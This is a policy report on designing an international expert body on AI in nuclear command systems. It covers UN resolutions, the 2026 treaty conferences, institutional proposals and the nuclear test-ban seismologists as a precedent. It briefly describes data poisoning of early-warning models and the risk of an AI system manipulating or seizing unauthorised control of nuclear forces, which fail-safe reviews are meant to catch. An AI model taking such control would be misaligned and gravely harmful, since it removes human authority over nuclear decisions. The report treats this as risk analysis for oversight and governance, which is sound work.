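# How to design a standing international expert body on AI and nuclear risk

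## AI in nuclear command systems, and the gap among UN bodies

A standing international expert body on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear risk would assess for governments, with no fixed end date, how AI and other new technologies change the chance of nuclear war. The United Nations has no such body, but it has a scientific panel on AI, another on the effects of nuclear war, and a December 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons.

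AI and nuclear risk overlap in the systems that control nuclear weapons. Nine states have these weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each needs people, sensors, computers and communication links to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the orders. Together these are usually called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3.

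### How NC3 works, and where AI can enter it

The work of nuclear command begins with detection. In the most developed systems, satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars then track its path. A person or a machine has to distinguish a missile from a fire, a space launch or sunlight on high cloud, and machine learning does this kind of sorting well in other fields.

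In the next stage, assessment, officers compare reports from different sensors and judge whether they are seeing an attack, how large it is, who launched it and where it is going. AI could merge the sensor data, estimate the targets and likely damage, or, more ambitiously, predict an adversary's intentions.

The decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to a head of state or government, or to a very small group. Military advisers present options that planners drew up long before. AI could rank these options, propose new ones or simulate the adversary's response. After the decision, the order goes to the crews of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, with codes that prove it is genuine. The communication links that carry it have to keep working during an attack. AI could reroute messages around broken links and watch the network for intruders.

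A missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between continents, and one launched from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Detection and assessment use up part of that time, so a leader who wants to decide before the warheads land may have only minutes.

Nuclear command systems have used computers for decades. AI here means software that learns from large datasets instead of following rules that a programmer wrote in advance. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026), by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses this definition. The distinction affects how engineers check a system. They can read a programmer's rules and judge whether they are right, but a trained model has no such list, so they have to judge it mostly by how it performs on test cases.

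It is hard to establish how far the nuclear-armed states have brought AI into their nuclear command systems. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams". Daryl Kimball quoted the remark that July in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a speech to an assembly of Nobel laureates. But the quoted remark does not show that AI is used in missile warning or in advice to the president, because a command of that size analyses data for many purposes.

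*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), by Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, compares how the United States, China and Russia discuss the subject. The comparison comes from a table by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. All three countries are interested in better early warning. American sources also stress decision support and integrated planning, while Chinese sources name command and decision-making as a major field for AI. Russian sources describe AI as already in use for decision support in day-to-day activities and as helpful in planning retaliation. Patil and Rawat see little sign that India will shift toward automation in the short to medium term.

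This is evidence about what states want, or want others to think they want, but only weak evidence about what they have installed, which they keep secret. An expert body that worked only from public documents would start with roughly the same evidence.

### Three routes to greater risk, and the possible benefits

The most obvious danger is that an AI system will produce wrong outputs. Developers train a model to recognise an attack by using examples, but there has never been a nuclear missile attack to record, so they have to rely on simulations and missile tests. Mennesson and Harjani warn that a system that does well in simulation may perform poorly in real operation. They also warn that an adversary could tamper with the training data to make the system ignore a particular threat, and that nobody might notice until a crisis.

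Because real attacks are rare, even a warning system with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, a system examines 10,000 suspicious signals a year and mistakes a harmless one for an attack once in 10,000 times, which gives about one false alarm a year. The chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, and the system would never miss one. Over a thousand years, operators would see about a thousand false alarms and one real one, so any given alarm would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. If AI cut the error rate tenfold, they would see about a hundred false alarms over the same period, and any given alarm would still be about 99 per cent likely to be false.

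The better machine is clearly safer if its operators remember that last figure, but they may not. A crew that sees one alarm in ten years, from a system with an excellent record, will be strongly tempted to believe it. Specialists call this automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without the scrutiny one would give a colleague's. Mennesson and Harjani expect it to be strongest under pressure, since a model's recommendation can look more objective than a human judgement. Chinese strategic experts have also raised concerns about excessive trust, according to ORF. Automation bias makes a promise to keep a human "in the loop" less reassuring than it sounds, because a person who approves whatever appears on the screen adds no protection. The officers who set aside false alarms during the Cold War were useful because they doubted their instruments.

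At a forum in New York in November 2026, Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's mission to the UN, raised another concern, that the speed of AI could compress decision-making and leave fewer openings for de-escalation (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*). This seems odd at first, because if a computer does in ten seconds what used to take a staff five minutes, the leader should gain nearly five minutes to think.

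The risk depends on how commanders use the time AI saves. An adversary with the same technology will also move faster, and commanders may build the faster pace into their plans. Patil and Rawat argue that fast-moving technology could create incentives to strike first, and that a shorter decision cycle with less human oversight makes misperception and miscalculation more likely. Kimball argues that speed may endanger human oversight of the plans as well as of the decisions that rest on them. These arguments about incentives are plausible, but there has been no nuclear crisis with AI on both sides to check them against.

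Patil and Rawat acknowledge that using AI in NC3 could make processing more accurate, which could improve early warning, reduce false alarms and perhaps prevent an accidental launch. Fausto also accepted that AI could give commanders a better picture of events and identify threats more accurately. Outside NC3, AI could help with verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps an obligation. For instance, it could search satellite images of missile sites for changes that a human analyst would miss.

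The uses of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) differ too much to be judged together. A model that detects a failing communication link has very little in common with one that ranks options for retaliation. People who understand both machine learning and nuclear operations need to assess each function separately, and this is the main technical argument for an expert body.

### Resolution 80/23

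In autumn 2025, Mexico brought the subject to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security. The committee adopted the Mexican draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. On 1 December 2025, the full Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

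The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) has four operative paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, whether or not they use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. In the second, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies to that effect, including an assurance that the systems will not initiate a decision on nuclear use by themselves. States are to inform other governments of these measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". In the third, the Assembly calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be developed in existing disarmament forums within their current mandates. In the fourth, it puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026.

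The resolution uses the word "demands", but it is not binding. The larger problem is that the Assembly did not define human control, and the states that have promised it have promised different things. The preamble contains two such promises. China and the United States affirmed in November 2024 the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and Britain have a policy of human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

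Under the US–Chinese wording, a state could hand all detection and assessment to a machine as long as a person makes the final decision. The Franco-British wording also covers the information that person relies on and how the order is carried out. The Assembly's demand is wider still and covers command systems as a whole. Mennesson and Harjani's list of open questions includes what control and oversight mean, and how anyone can hold a state to account for systems it will not describe.

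No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists six of them among the nine votes against: the United States, Russia, France, Britain, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

RSIS reports the reasons several of these governments gave. The United States, France and Britain objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3. Their objection has some merit, because the preamble discusses opportunities for AI to aid disarmament through verification and transparency but does not mention better early warning. China abstained, though its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. Russia held that the Assembly should not take up the matter before the nuclear-weapon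 states had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan found the text too narrow because AI can also affect nuclear risk outside NC3, and complained that it overlooked differences in how states run their command systems and how much they disclose.

Mennesson and Harjani suspect a simpler motive for the votes against, namely that even a non-binding text creates expectations about how nuclear-weapon states should behave, and these states did not want them. Both explanations can be true, but it is still useful to take the stated objections at face value when designing a body, because they call for different remedies. A body that covered benefits as well as risks would meet the three Western powers' complaint, and a subject wider than NC3 would meet part of Pakistan's. Neither change would address Russia's objection, which was to the forum and the order of discussion. Most of these governments did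 not dispute human control itself, and four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had already endorsed some version of it.

### The treaty conferences of 2026

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain as nuclear-weapon states and commits its other members to forgo nuclear weapons. Members meet every few years to review the treaty. They decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no participant formally objects.

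The 2026 conference lasted four weeks, and its draft addressed AI from early on. The first version called for effective human control of nuclear weapons at all times. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that many states supported this, but that several thought the draft too weak on AI in command systems, and several wanted an explicit requirement of human control over decisions on use. The text grew stronger for a while, and the second revision called for "full and effective maintenance" of human control and for measures to reduce the risks of AI.

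Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* explains that the third revision replaced the language on human control with a general reference to discussions of the "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies". InDepthNews (2026) reports that the final version had no language on AI in nuclear command systems, and that Russia alone had opposed it in earlier drafts. If Russia's objection led to the removal, one government was enough to take out wording that many others had wanted to strengthen.

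The conference closed on 22 May without an agreed outcome, so the wording was not adopted. It was the third review conference in a row to end this way, a first in the treaty's history (Elbahtimy, 2026, *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had presented four drafts but did not put the last one up for adoption. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions, which the American delegation insisted on keeping and Iran refused to accept. AI was not the main obstacle, so the conference is poor evidence that states cannot agree on AI and nuclear weapons. It is better evidence that, under a consensus rule, a dispute over one subject can block text on another that few governments would fight for until the last day.

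The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), a ban in force since 2021 that no nuclear-armed state has joined, found it easier to agree. At their first review conference, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned against the risks of AI in command systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended, according to an Associated Press report carried by 95.5 WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Another 26 countries that have signed but not ratified the treaty took part, and 46 others observed. Work on the subject clearly has wide support, but from states that have no nuclear command systems of their own to describe or change.

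### What the existing bodies leave out

Under their terms of reference, neither the UN's scientific panel on AI nor its panel on nuclear war covers new ways that AI might cause a nuclear war. The AI panel deals only with non-military matters, and the nuclear panel studies the effects of such a war but not its causes. Resolution 80/23 links the two subjects, but the General Assembly created no expert group to study them.

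Newer UN texts on AI have not closed the gap. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial questions, adopted a Russian draft on the governance of AI by 79 votes to 57. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reported that the draft left out military uses.

Governments could widen an existing mandate or, as Russia prefers, leave the matter to talks among nuclear-armed states. If they want a dedicated body, they can choose from four models, which differ mainly in whom the members answer to.

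Members of an independent scientific panel serve in a personal capacity, which means they take no instructions from a government or employer. They assess the evidence and publish what they find. Such a panel could report, for example, on how trained models behave when real examples are scarce, even if the findings embarrassed a nuclear-armed state. It would have trouble getting access to secret information.

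Governments name the members of a group of governmental experts, and the group usually adopts its report by consensus. An agreed report carries political weight because the states concerned have accepted its wording. Such a group would be well suited to settling what "human control" requires at each step from detection to the sending of orders. But any one member can block the report, much as at the NPT conference.

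Advisory boards give continuing advice to an organisation's members or its head, such as the UN Secretary-General or the director of a treaty body, often in answer to particular questions. A board can be small and start quickly, but its influence depends heavily on whether those it advises want to listen.

An inspectorate has far greater powers. Its staff may visit sites and examine records to check whether a state is meeting an obligation. An inspectorate for AI in NC3 is a distant prospect, because no treaty yet imposes an obligation that inspectors could check, and they would need access to some of the software that states guard most closely.

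Choosing among these models requires decisions about mandate, membership and participation. The mandate sets the body's tasks, limits and lifetime, including whether it studies only NC3 or every way new technology could lead to nuclear war, whether it also weighs benefits, and whether it may see secret material. Membership covers who sits on the body, who appoints them, and whether one member can block a report. Participation concerns people without a seat, including companies that develop AI models, researchers and campaigners outside government, and communities harmed by the use, testing or production of nuclear weapons.

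## Proposals for an expert body, and the UN's current work on military AI

Several groups proposed such a body in 2025 and 2026. They wrote far more about its tasks than about its members, and almost nothing about how it would make decisions.

### The youth forum's working group

On 16 and 17 October 2025, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs brought early-career professionals and advocates to New York for the first UN Youth4Disarmament Forum. In their outcome document, *Addressing Nuclear Risks in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, the participants asked governments to set up a Working Group on Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Risk. The document carries a disclaimer that these are the participants' views and not necessarily those of the UN.

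The group would study how new technologies affect nuclear risk and agree on common terms. It would draw up a shared classification of risks, then write templates for national reports and practical standards for transparency. Agreeing on terms first makes sense because governments cannot usefully compare reports on AI in early warning until they agree on what counts as AI and where early warning ends. The participants also wanted nuclear-armed states to report where they are exploring or using AI in nuclear functions, and who oversees it.

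Besides NC3, they included cyber operations, space, quantum technology and 3D printing, and they listed benefits as well as dangers. That breadth would address some of the objections to resolution 80/23.

The participants wanted the group to work inside an existing forum, and named the First Committee, the NPT and TPNW review cycles, and the risk-reduction talks among the P5 (the five permanent members of the Security Council, which are also the NPT's recognised nuclear-weapon states). They did not choose among these, though the choice would largely determine the group's membership. Every UN member sits on the First Committee, which can decide by majority vote. NPT meetings work by consensus, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. A group under the TPNW would probably be the easiest to create, but none of its members would have a nuclear command system. A group within the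 P5 talks would include only those five states, all of which have such systems. The participants also did not say whether the group should be made up of diplomats or scientists.

Their proposal for a second body, on counterspace weapons, which disable or destroy satellites, is much more definite. Member states would ask the Secretary-General to set up an international scientific and policy panel with experts from government, universities and civil society, including young people. It would cover physical attacks and other interference, from the ground or from orbit, and submit its findings to the First Committee. This panel would therefore have a subject, an appointing authority, a rough membership and a recipient for its reports, most of which the working group lacks. The same outline would suit a panel on AI with few changes. The two panels' work would overlap, because satellites provide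 the first warning of a missile attack and both panels would have reason to study interference with them.

### An agency founded by the P5

Between 2022 and 2024, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy held four roundtables for experts from the P5 countries. The last, in December 2024, covered AI in NC3. Two documents followed in February 2025, but only one proposes a new organisation.

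The two hosts wrote the more cautious document, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025). They warned that the experts had disagreed and that their summary was not a consensus text. Their proposals all rely on existing arrangements. They suggested that the P5 hold regular meetings of senior military leaders and diplomats on AI, and add AI to their shared glossary of nuclear terms. They also wanted AI discussed in the experts' track that the P5 had recently added to their official talks.

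The Strategic Foresight Group went further in *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), a paper with the Future of Life Institute, a funder of the dialogue. The two organisations proposed periodic technical meetings at which the P5 would review how well they were keeping to any principles or agreements they had adopted. Senior military leaders would meet every two years, or "at least" that often in the Future of Life Institute's short summary. The P5 would also create an intergovernmental agency for AI in NC3, which would recommend standards, suggest common ways to test systems, run training and convene summits. Other states could join later. If governments resisted, the agency could start with joint training alone and take on the rest in phases.

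The two organisations acknowledged that secrecy conflicts with transparency and that the five governments may not yet know how they want to use AI in nuclear command. They also noted that a government about to spend heavily on the technology may prefer to deny the risks to keep public support. The paper concedes that it may be "utopian" to demand any transparency about algorithms, which, unlike missiles, are invisible from outside. It therefore gives priority to explainability, the principle that a system's own operators should be able to understand its decisions. The agency fits these limits because it would recommend standards but have no power to check whether anyone followed them.

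Before an agency's members could do much else, they would have to settle whether the P5 should write standards for this technology at all. According to the hosts' summary, the experts held that military systems, and nuclear ones above all, should not use neural networks, because the networks' behaviour is too unpredictable. Neural networks underlie image recognition and large language models, so this would exclude most of what people now mean by AI. The Future of Life Institute and its partner were less strict, accepting that a state might use probabilistic AI to detect threats if it had another source of information to compare. Testing standards would be largely pointless unless members took this second view. A ban looks less likely, given that US Strategic Command already calls machine learning integral to its mission.

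### A platform for all nine, and a standing group

Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) note in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the P5 might believe any limit they accepted in NPT forums would put them at a disadvantage against India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. An agency of five has the same problem, which could weaken an agreement's content as well as limit its reach.

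The three researchers work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and they studied where such talks should happen more closely than anyone else. They saw promise in the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands began in 2023 and which include companies and researchers as well as governments. But they thought wide participation and slow progress might make talks on military AI a poor place for nuclear questions. The UN's disarmament forums have a different problem, because some states without nuclear weapons suspect that talk of "risk reduction" makes possessing these weapons look normal and distracts from abolishing them. A body with "nuclear risk" in its name could therefore lose support among the governments that voted for resolution 80/23.

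Su and colleagues pointed to an informal model, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament, which the United States launched. Officials from more than 40 states take part, including nuclear-armed states inside and outside the NPT. They are unlikely to reach a consensus, but they may speak more frankly than they would in a negotiation. The researchers wanted to combine this model with the experience of UN expert groups on cyberspace, outer space and autonomous weapons, and concluded that a standalone platform for AI and nuclear weapons "could be a valuable step forwards". They did not say who would host it or how long it would last.

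Their plan for the content is clearer. All nine nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then identify the systems where advanced AI worries them most and agree on technical limits for each, which they could revise as the technology changed. In the longer term, states could exchange the results of tests in which specialists attack a model to find its weaknesses. They could also set up hotlines and joint centres for handling AI incidents.

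AI often leaves a weapon's physical appearance unchanged, so inspectors would need a degree of access that the three researchers consider "practically impossible", even among cooperating states. That is a strong argument against starting with an inspectorate. The researchers also expect outside experts and companies to play a smaller part than in other talks on AI, because so few people, even within governments, know how nuclear systems work. Outsiders could still explain how AI models fail and advise on the less sensitive equipment. A panel made up only of independent scientists would therefore know much more about AI than about the nuclear systems it was meant to assess.

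Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association made the proposal closest to a standing expert body. In his July 2026 speech to the Nobel laureates, he said that nuclear-armed states should report regularly to "a standing group of governmental experts" on the AI tools in their command systems and their steps to limit the dangers. The group would discuss those dangers with the states and consider further restrictions. He presented the idea as building on resolution 80/23, in which the Assembly urged these states to publish their policies but did not appoint anyone to review them.

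The case for government experts is that some of them would have clearance to know the facts. But they would be less independent, since an official is unlikely to tell a UN meeting that their own government's early-warning software is unsafe. Kimball did not say how the group would make decisions or who would create it. His proposal would also need the consent of governments that have just refused to support a much less demanding resolution.

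### The Rome Declaration

Kimball's audience did not take up his idea. More than 200 people attended the meeting at the papal villas in Castel Gandolfo, according to *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026). They included Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, religious leaders, and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. On 16 July 2026 they issued the Rome Declaration, formally titled *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026).

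The signatories called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. They wanted nuclear-armed states to carry out fail-safe reviews, which look for ways that a person or an AI system could manipulate nuclear forces or take control of them without authority. They said little about institutions. They supported the UN's existing scientific panel on AI and asked for more research and dialogue on "new institutional pathways" for governing the technology, but they did not propose a new body on nuclear risk.

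The declaration is short and covers topics from job losses to self-improving AI, which left little room for institutional detail, so the gap should not be read as a sign of much hostility. But the declaration's support for the scientific panel does not fill the gap, because that panel is not allowed to study military uses. The treaty would also create work for experts, because somebody would have to say which kinds of integration are reckless, and a definition written by negotiators could be out of date within a few years. Clarke quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who thought the declaration's practical value would depend on whether governments and international organisations turned its principles into rules.

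Specialists had not agreed that autumn on whether new arrangements were necessary. On 14 October, SIPRI and Sweden's mission to the UN held a discussion in New York with a scientist from the Union of Concerned Scientists and an official from the UN disarmament office. The speakers considered whether the nuclear risks of AI call for new measures or for changes to existing ones (SIPRI, 2026).

### Resolution 80/58 and the Geneva exchanges

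The General Assembly has meanwhile begun a separate process on military AI in general. In 2024 it asked Secretary-General António Guterres to collect views on the subject, excluding autonomous weapons. He received 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. A similar request on autonomous weapons had brought replies from 73 states. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, took the difference as a sign that governments had less developed positions on the wider subject. In his report, published in June 2025, Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans would make any decision on nuclear use, and recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI as a whole.

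On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. It provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to all states, the Red Cross, universities, companies and campaign groups. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against.

The Assembly voted the same day on resolution 80/23, which concerns nuclear command. Bruun and colleagues list France, Britain and Pakistan among the co-sponsors of 80/58, and China voted for it, but none of the four supported 80/23. Several nuclear-armed states are evidently willing to discuss military AI at the UN as long as the subject is not their nuclear command systems. An expert body within the wider process on military AI could therefore count on more support than a separate one, but it might spend little time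 on nuclear weapons.

*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that most of the discussion at the exchanges of 15 to 17 June 2026 concerned conventional operations, such as software that helps to pick targets. Some participants warned about AI in nuclear command, and many insisted that humans must make nuclear decisions. Proposals ranged from a legal ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges and information sharing, but the participants reached no consensus on any of them. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and the United States did not attend.

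Campaigners took part in the sessions. In its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), prepared for a session on possible rules, Privacy International pointed out that human rights law already binds states in peace and war, including when they develop AI. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*, describe the meeting as the second stage of the process that began with the 2024 resolution.

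Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the fullest account of the Geneva meeting, reports that the main subject was what should come next. Most states wanted a new UN process open to everyone, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state may join. Its members would be national delegations, so it could host negotiations but would not by itself supply independent evidence. Several governments wanted it to concentrate on a few topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

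Russia said it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the major powers. It proposed using the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all member states and adopts recommendations by consensus. Just Security calls this perhaps "mischievous", because an American objection to an agenda item on emerging technologies had kept the Commission from meeting formally in 2026. The article also suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to join a new process, since each could block whatever it disliked. That is probably right, but the rule would also expose a working group to the kind of veto that removed the language on AI from the NPT draft.

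The exchanges were inconclusive on substance, as Kimball said, but the sponsors did get a next step. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour, five more than in committee the year before. Nguyen (2026) reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The term suggests something more regular than a single three-day meeting, though less than the working group many states had wanted.

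Diplomats also face a growing number of meetings on military AI. In November 2026 a conference of 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Kenya will host the next REAIM summit in April 2027. Just Security had already warned of "process fatigue", with states of every size struggling to follow the UN's working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and space. A small expert body that met a few times a year and published its findings would be less work for diplomats than another negotiation.

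### UNIDIR's centre

The week in Geneva did produce one permanent institution. On 17 June the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which is based in the city, opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security for research, dialogue and training. The institute's head, Robin Geiss, said that all five major nuclear powers had given it money, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026).

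All five P5 states have funded UNIDIR, which is surprising given that the United States and Russia voted against resolution 80/58 and the United States did not attend the exchanges. A grant to a research centre commits a government to very little, and a donor need not accept the researchers' conclusions. Still, the P5 have agreed on hardly anything else in this field, and a proposal that drew on UNIDIR's work would start with an institution that all five have been willing to fund.

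In October 2026 Geiss announced three further projects. The first was a forum, due to open on 22 October, for people from "every relevant sector and all over the world" to work on military AI. He was vague about what it would do. The second was a framework of practical, voluntary guidelines for responsible behaviour by industry, consistent with international law and human rights. UNIDIR planned to consult defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors. Geiss reasoned that companies make many of the design and development decisions that largely determine whether a military system will be reliable and predictable. The third concerned the misuse of AI by armed groups.

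He also said that AI is entering early warning, intelligence and reconnaissance gradually, and that it is "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". Any expert body would face this problem. No single step looks like handing over a nuclear decision, so someone would have to follow the changes for years to see their combined effect, which a group that dissolves after one report cannot do.

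The centre could do some of this work, since it is permanent and already has researchers. But the Assembly has not asked it for regular assessments of nuclear risk, and nuclear-armed states do not report to it. It also depends on their money, which could become awkward if its findings embarrassed one of them. For now it looks better suited to supporting an expert body, as a secretariat or a source of research, than to replacing one.

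### The American objection, and a bilateral route

The United States voted for the 2024 resolution on military AI but against the 2025 text. Its delegation explained that the 2025 text risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the change to President Trump's aim of winning a race for global dominance in AI. The administration has also argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would violate national sovereignty.

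Resolution 80/58 arranged three days of talks and gave nobody control over anything, so the American objection is hard to accept as a description of it. But the delegation was objecting to where such talks might lead, and some of the proposals support that concern. The Future of Life Institute and its partner wrote that the agency they proposed might eventually grow into "an organisation for global governance", which is almost exactly what the delegation said it feared. The objection applies less to an expert panel that only assesses evidence. Kimball's group falls somewhere in between, since it would consider further limits on AI tools but could not impose them.

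Even a modest design might not persuade the United States to join. A Just Security article considers it almost certain that the current US administration would not take part directly in any UN process on military AI. The article proposes starting without the United States and leaving a seat open for it. That works tolerably well for a panel that relies on published research, but badly for a group meant to receive reports from nuclear-armed states, because a country with one of the two largest arsenals would be missing.

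Washington may prefer to deal with Beijing directly. Under a September 2026 proposal, the United States and China would set up an alert system for AI safety problems that could threaten national security. In the ABC News report, Geiss cited the proposal as a sign that worry about AI now crosses political blocs. He meant it as encouragement for the UN's efforts, but a government that dislikes UN bodies could equally use a bilateral channel as a reason to do without them.

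Two governments can move faster than the UN's 193 member states, and they can tell each other things that neither would say in public. Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants a multilateral group, but he also insists that multilateral talks must not delay direct talks between Washington and Beijing or between Washington and Moscow. But a channel between only Washington and Beijing leaves out the other seven nuclear-armed states, including Russia, and gives countries without nuclear weapons no information about a danger they share.

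An alert system would also do a different job from an expert body. It is used once something has gone wrong, when a quick message may stop the other side from misreading a malfunction as an attack. An expert body would work years earlier, studying which malfunctions are likely and which uses of AI to avoid. The American and Chinese officials who ran the alerts would need some of that knowledge, because they would have to agree in advance on which failures are serious enough to report.

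## The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban, 1976–1996

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, most of them seismologists, to work out how states could detect underground nuclear explosions. No treaty banned such explosions then, and the conference did not start negotiating one until 1994. By that time the group had designed a detection system and tested it twice on a global scale.

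### The question left open in 1958

Underground tests were always the hardest to detect. In September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in Nevada that was deep enough to trap all its radioactive debris. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that the seismic signal had carried only 400 kilometres. After seismologists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, citing a record from Alaska. That record was also weak evidence, because it contained many other signals of similar size from the same day. Console (2025), an Italian seismologist who served in the group, recounts the episode in *The GSE Story*, a lecture to a conference of the test-ban organisation.

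The distance had political consequences because, if stations could pick up a small test only within 400 kilometres, monitoring the Soviet Union would take many stations on Soviet soil.

In July 1958, American, Soviet and other scientists met in Geneva for a Conference of Experts on detecting violations of a possible test ban. They agreed fairly easily about explosions in the air, on the surface and in the ocean, which give off sound, radio waves or radioactive debris. Deep underground explosions were harder because distant observers can detect only their seismic waves, which can look like those of an earthquake. The British delegation proposed a network, never built, of 160 to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten sensors. It would have correctly identified 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to a 5-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to look into the rest. The Soviet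 side expected about 20 of these unidentified events a year, while the Americans expected 100.

In 1963 a treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Seismologists kept working on how to detect underground tests, and in 1969 SIPRI published a study by specialists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers. They thought a network could easily detect explosions of 10 kilotons or more anywhere, but would struggle below 1 kiloton, especially if the tester muffled the blast. Experts met again in Geneva in July 1973. Two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, left convinced that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent working group with a clear mandate from governments. Sweden proposed the group to the disarmament conference in Geneva in spring 1976, and the conference agreed on 22 July.

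### A narrow task for government scientists

The conference asked the group to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system". Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, quotes this mandate in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?* (2013) and explains how the group carried it out. The system would need a global network of seismic stations, a way to exchange their data, and centres to process it. For political reasons, the conference confined the group to seismology, although other methods could also detect explosions.

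The mandate kept the members away from the questions that divided their governments. They did not discuss whether to ban tests, and they had no authority to say who had cheated. The Canadian member's confidential report to his government, *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), notes that the terms of reference excluded even how states might use the data to check a treaty. The group would help every government get the same data and leave each to draw its own conclusions.

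Dahlman stresses that nobody treated the work as a substitute for negotiations or as a commitment to begin them. A government that disliked the idea of a test ban could therefore send a seismologist without conceding anything.

Governments appointed the members, so the group was much closer to a group of governmental experts than to an independent scientific panel. The first four sessions drew scientists from 27 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, both German states, India and Pakistan. China and France were absent at first, though China later joined as an observer and then as a full participant.

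The group met for about four weeks a year, but most of the work took place in the members' own countries, where hundreds of people built stations and analysed data. Dahlman thinks the official link to the conference made governments more willing to pay for this. The group had unusual control over its own leadership and only two chairmen in twenty years. Five study groups, each led by two scientists, dealt with the technical subjects. In three of them, one leader came from a Western country and the other from the Soviet bloc, according to a progress report from the Conference on Disarmament (1986).

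All the reports needed consensus, which might have left them with very little content. The group partly avoided this by putting national material in appendices and by recording disagreements without resolving them. In its third report, which the Conference on Disarmament (1984) published, the members agreed on the whole main text and every recommendation, while appendices summarized national research and reflected the views of individual countries. In March 1986, some delegations wanted to tie the group's future work to progress on a test ban, and others thought this was outside its technical responsibilities. The group's report recorded both views and proposed dates for the next session. An AI body that had to work by consensus could use both methods.

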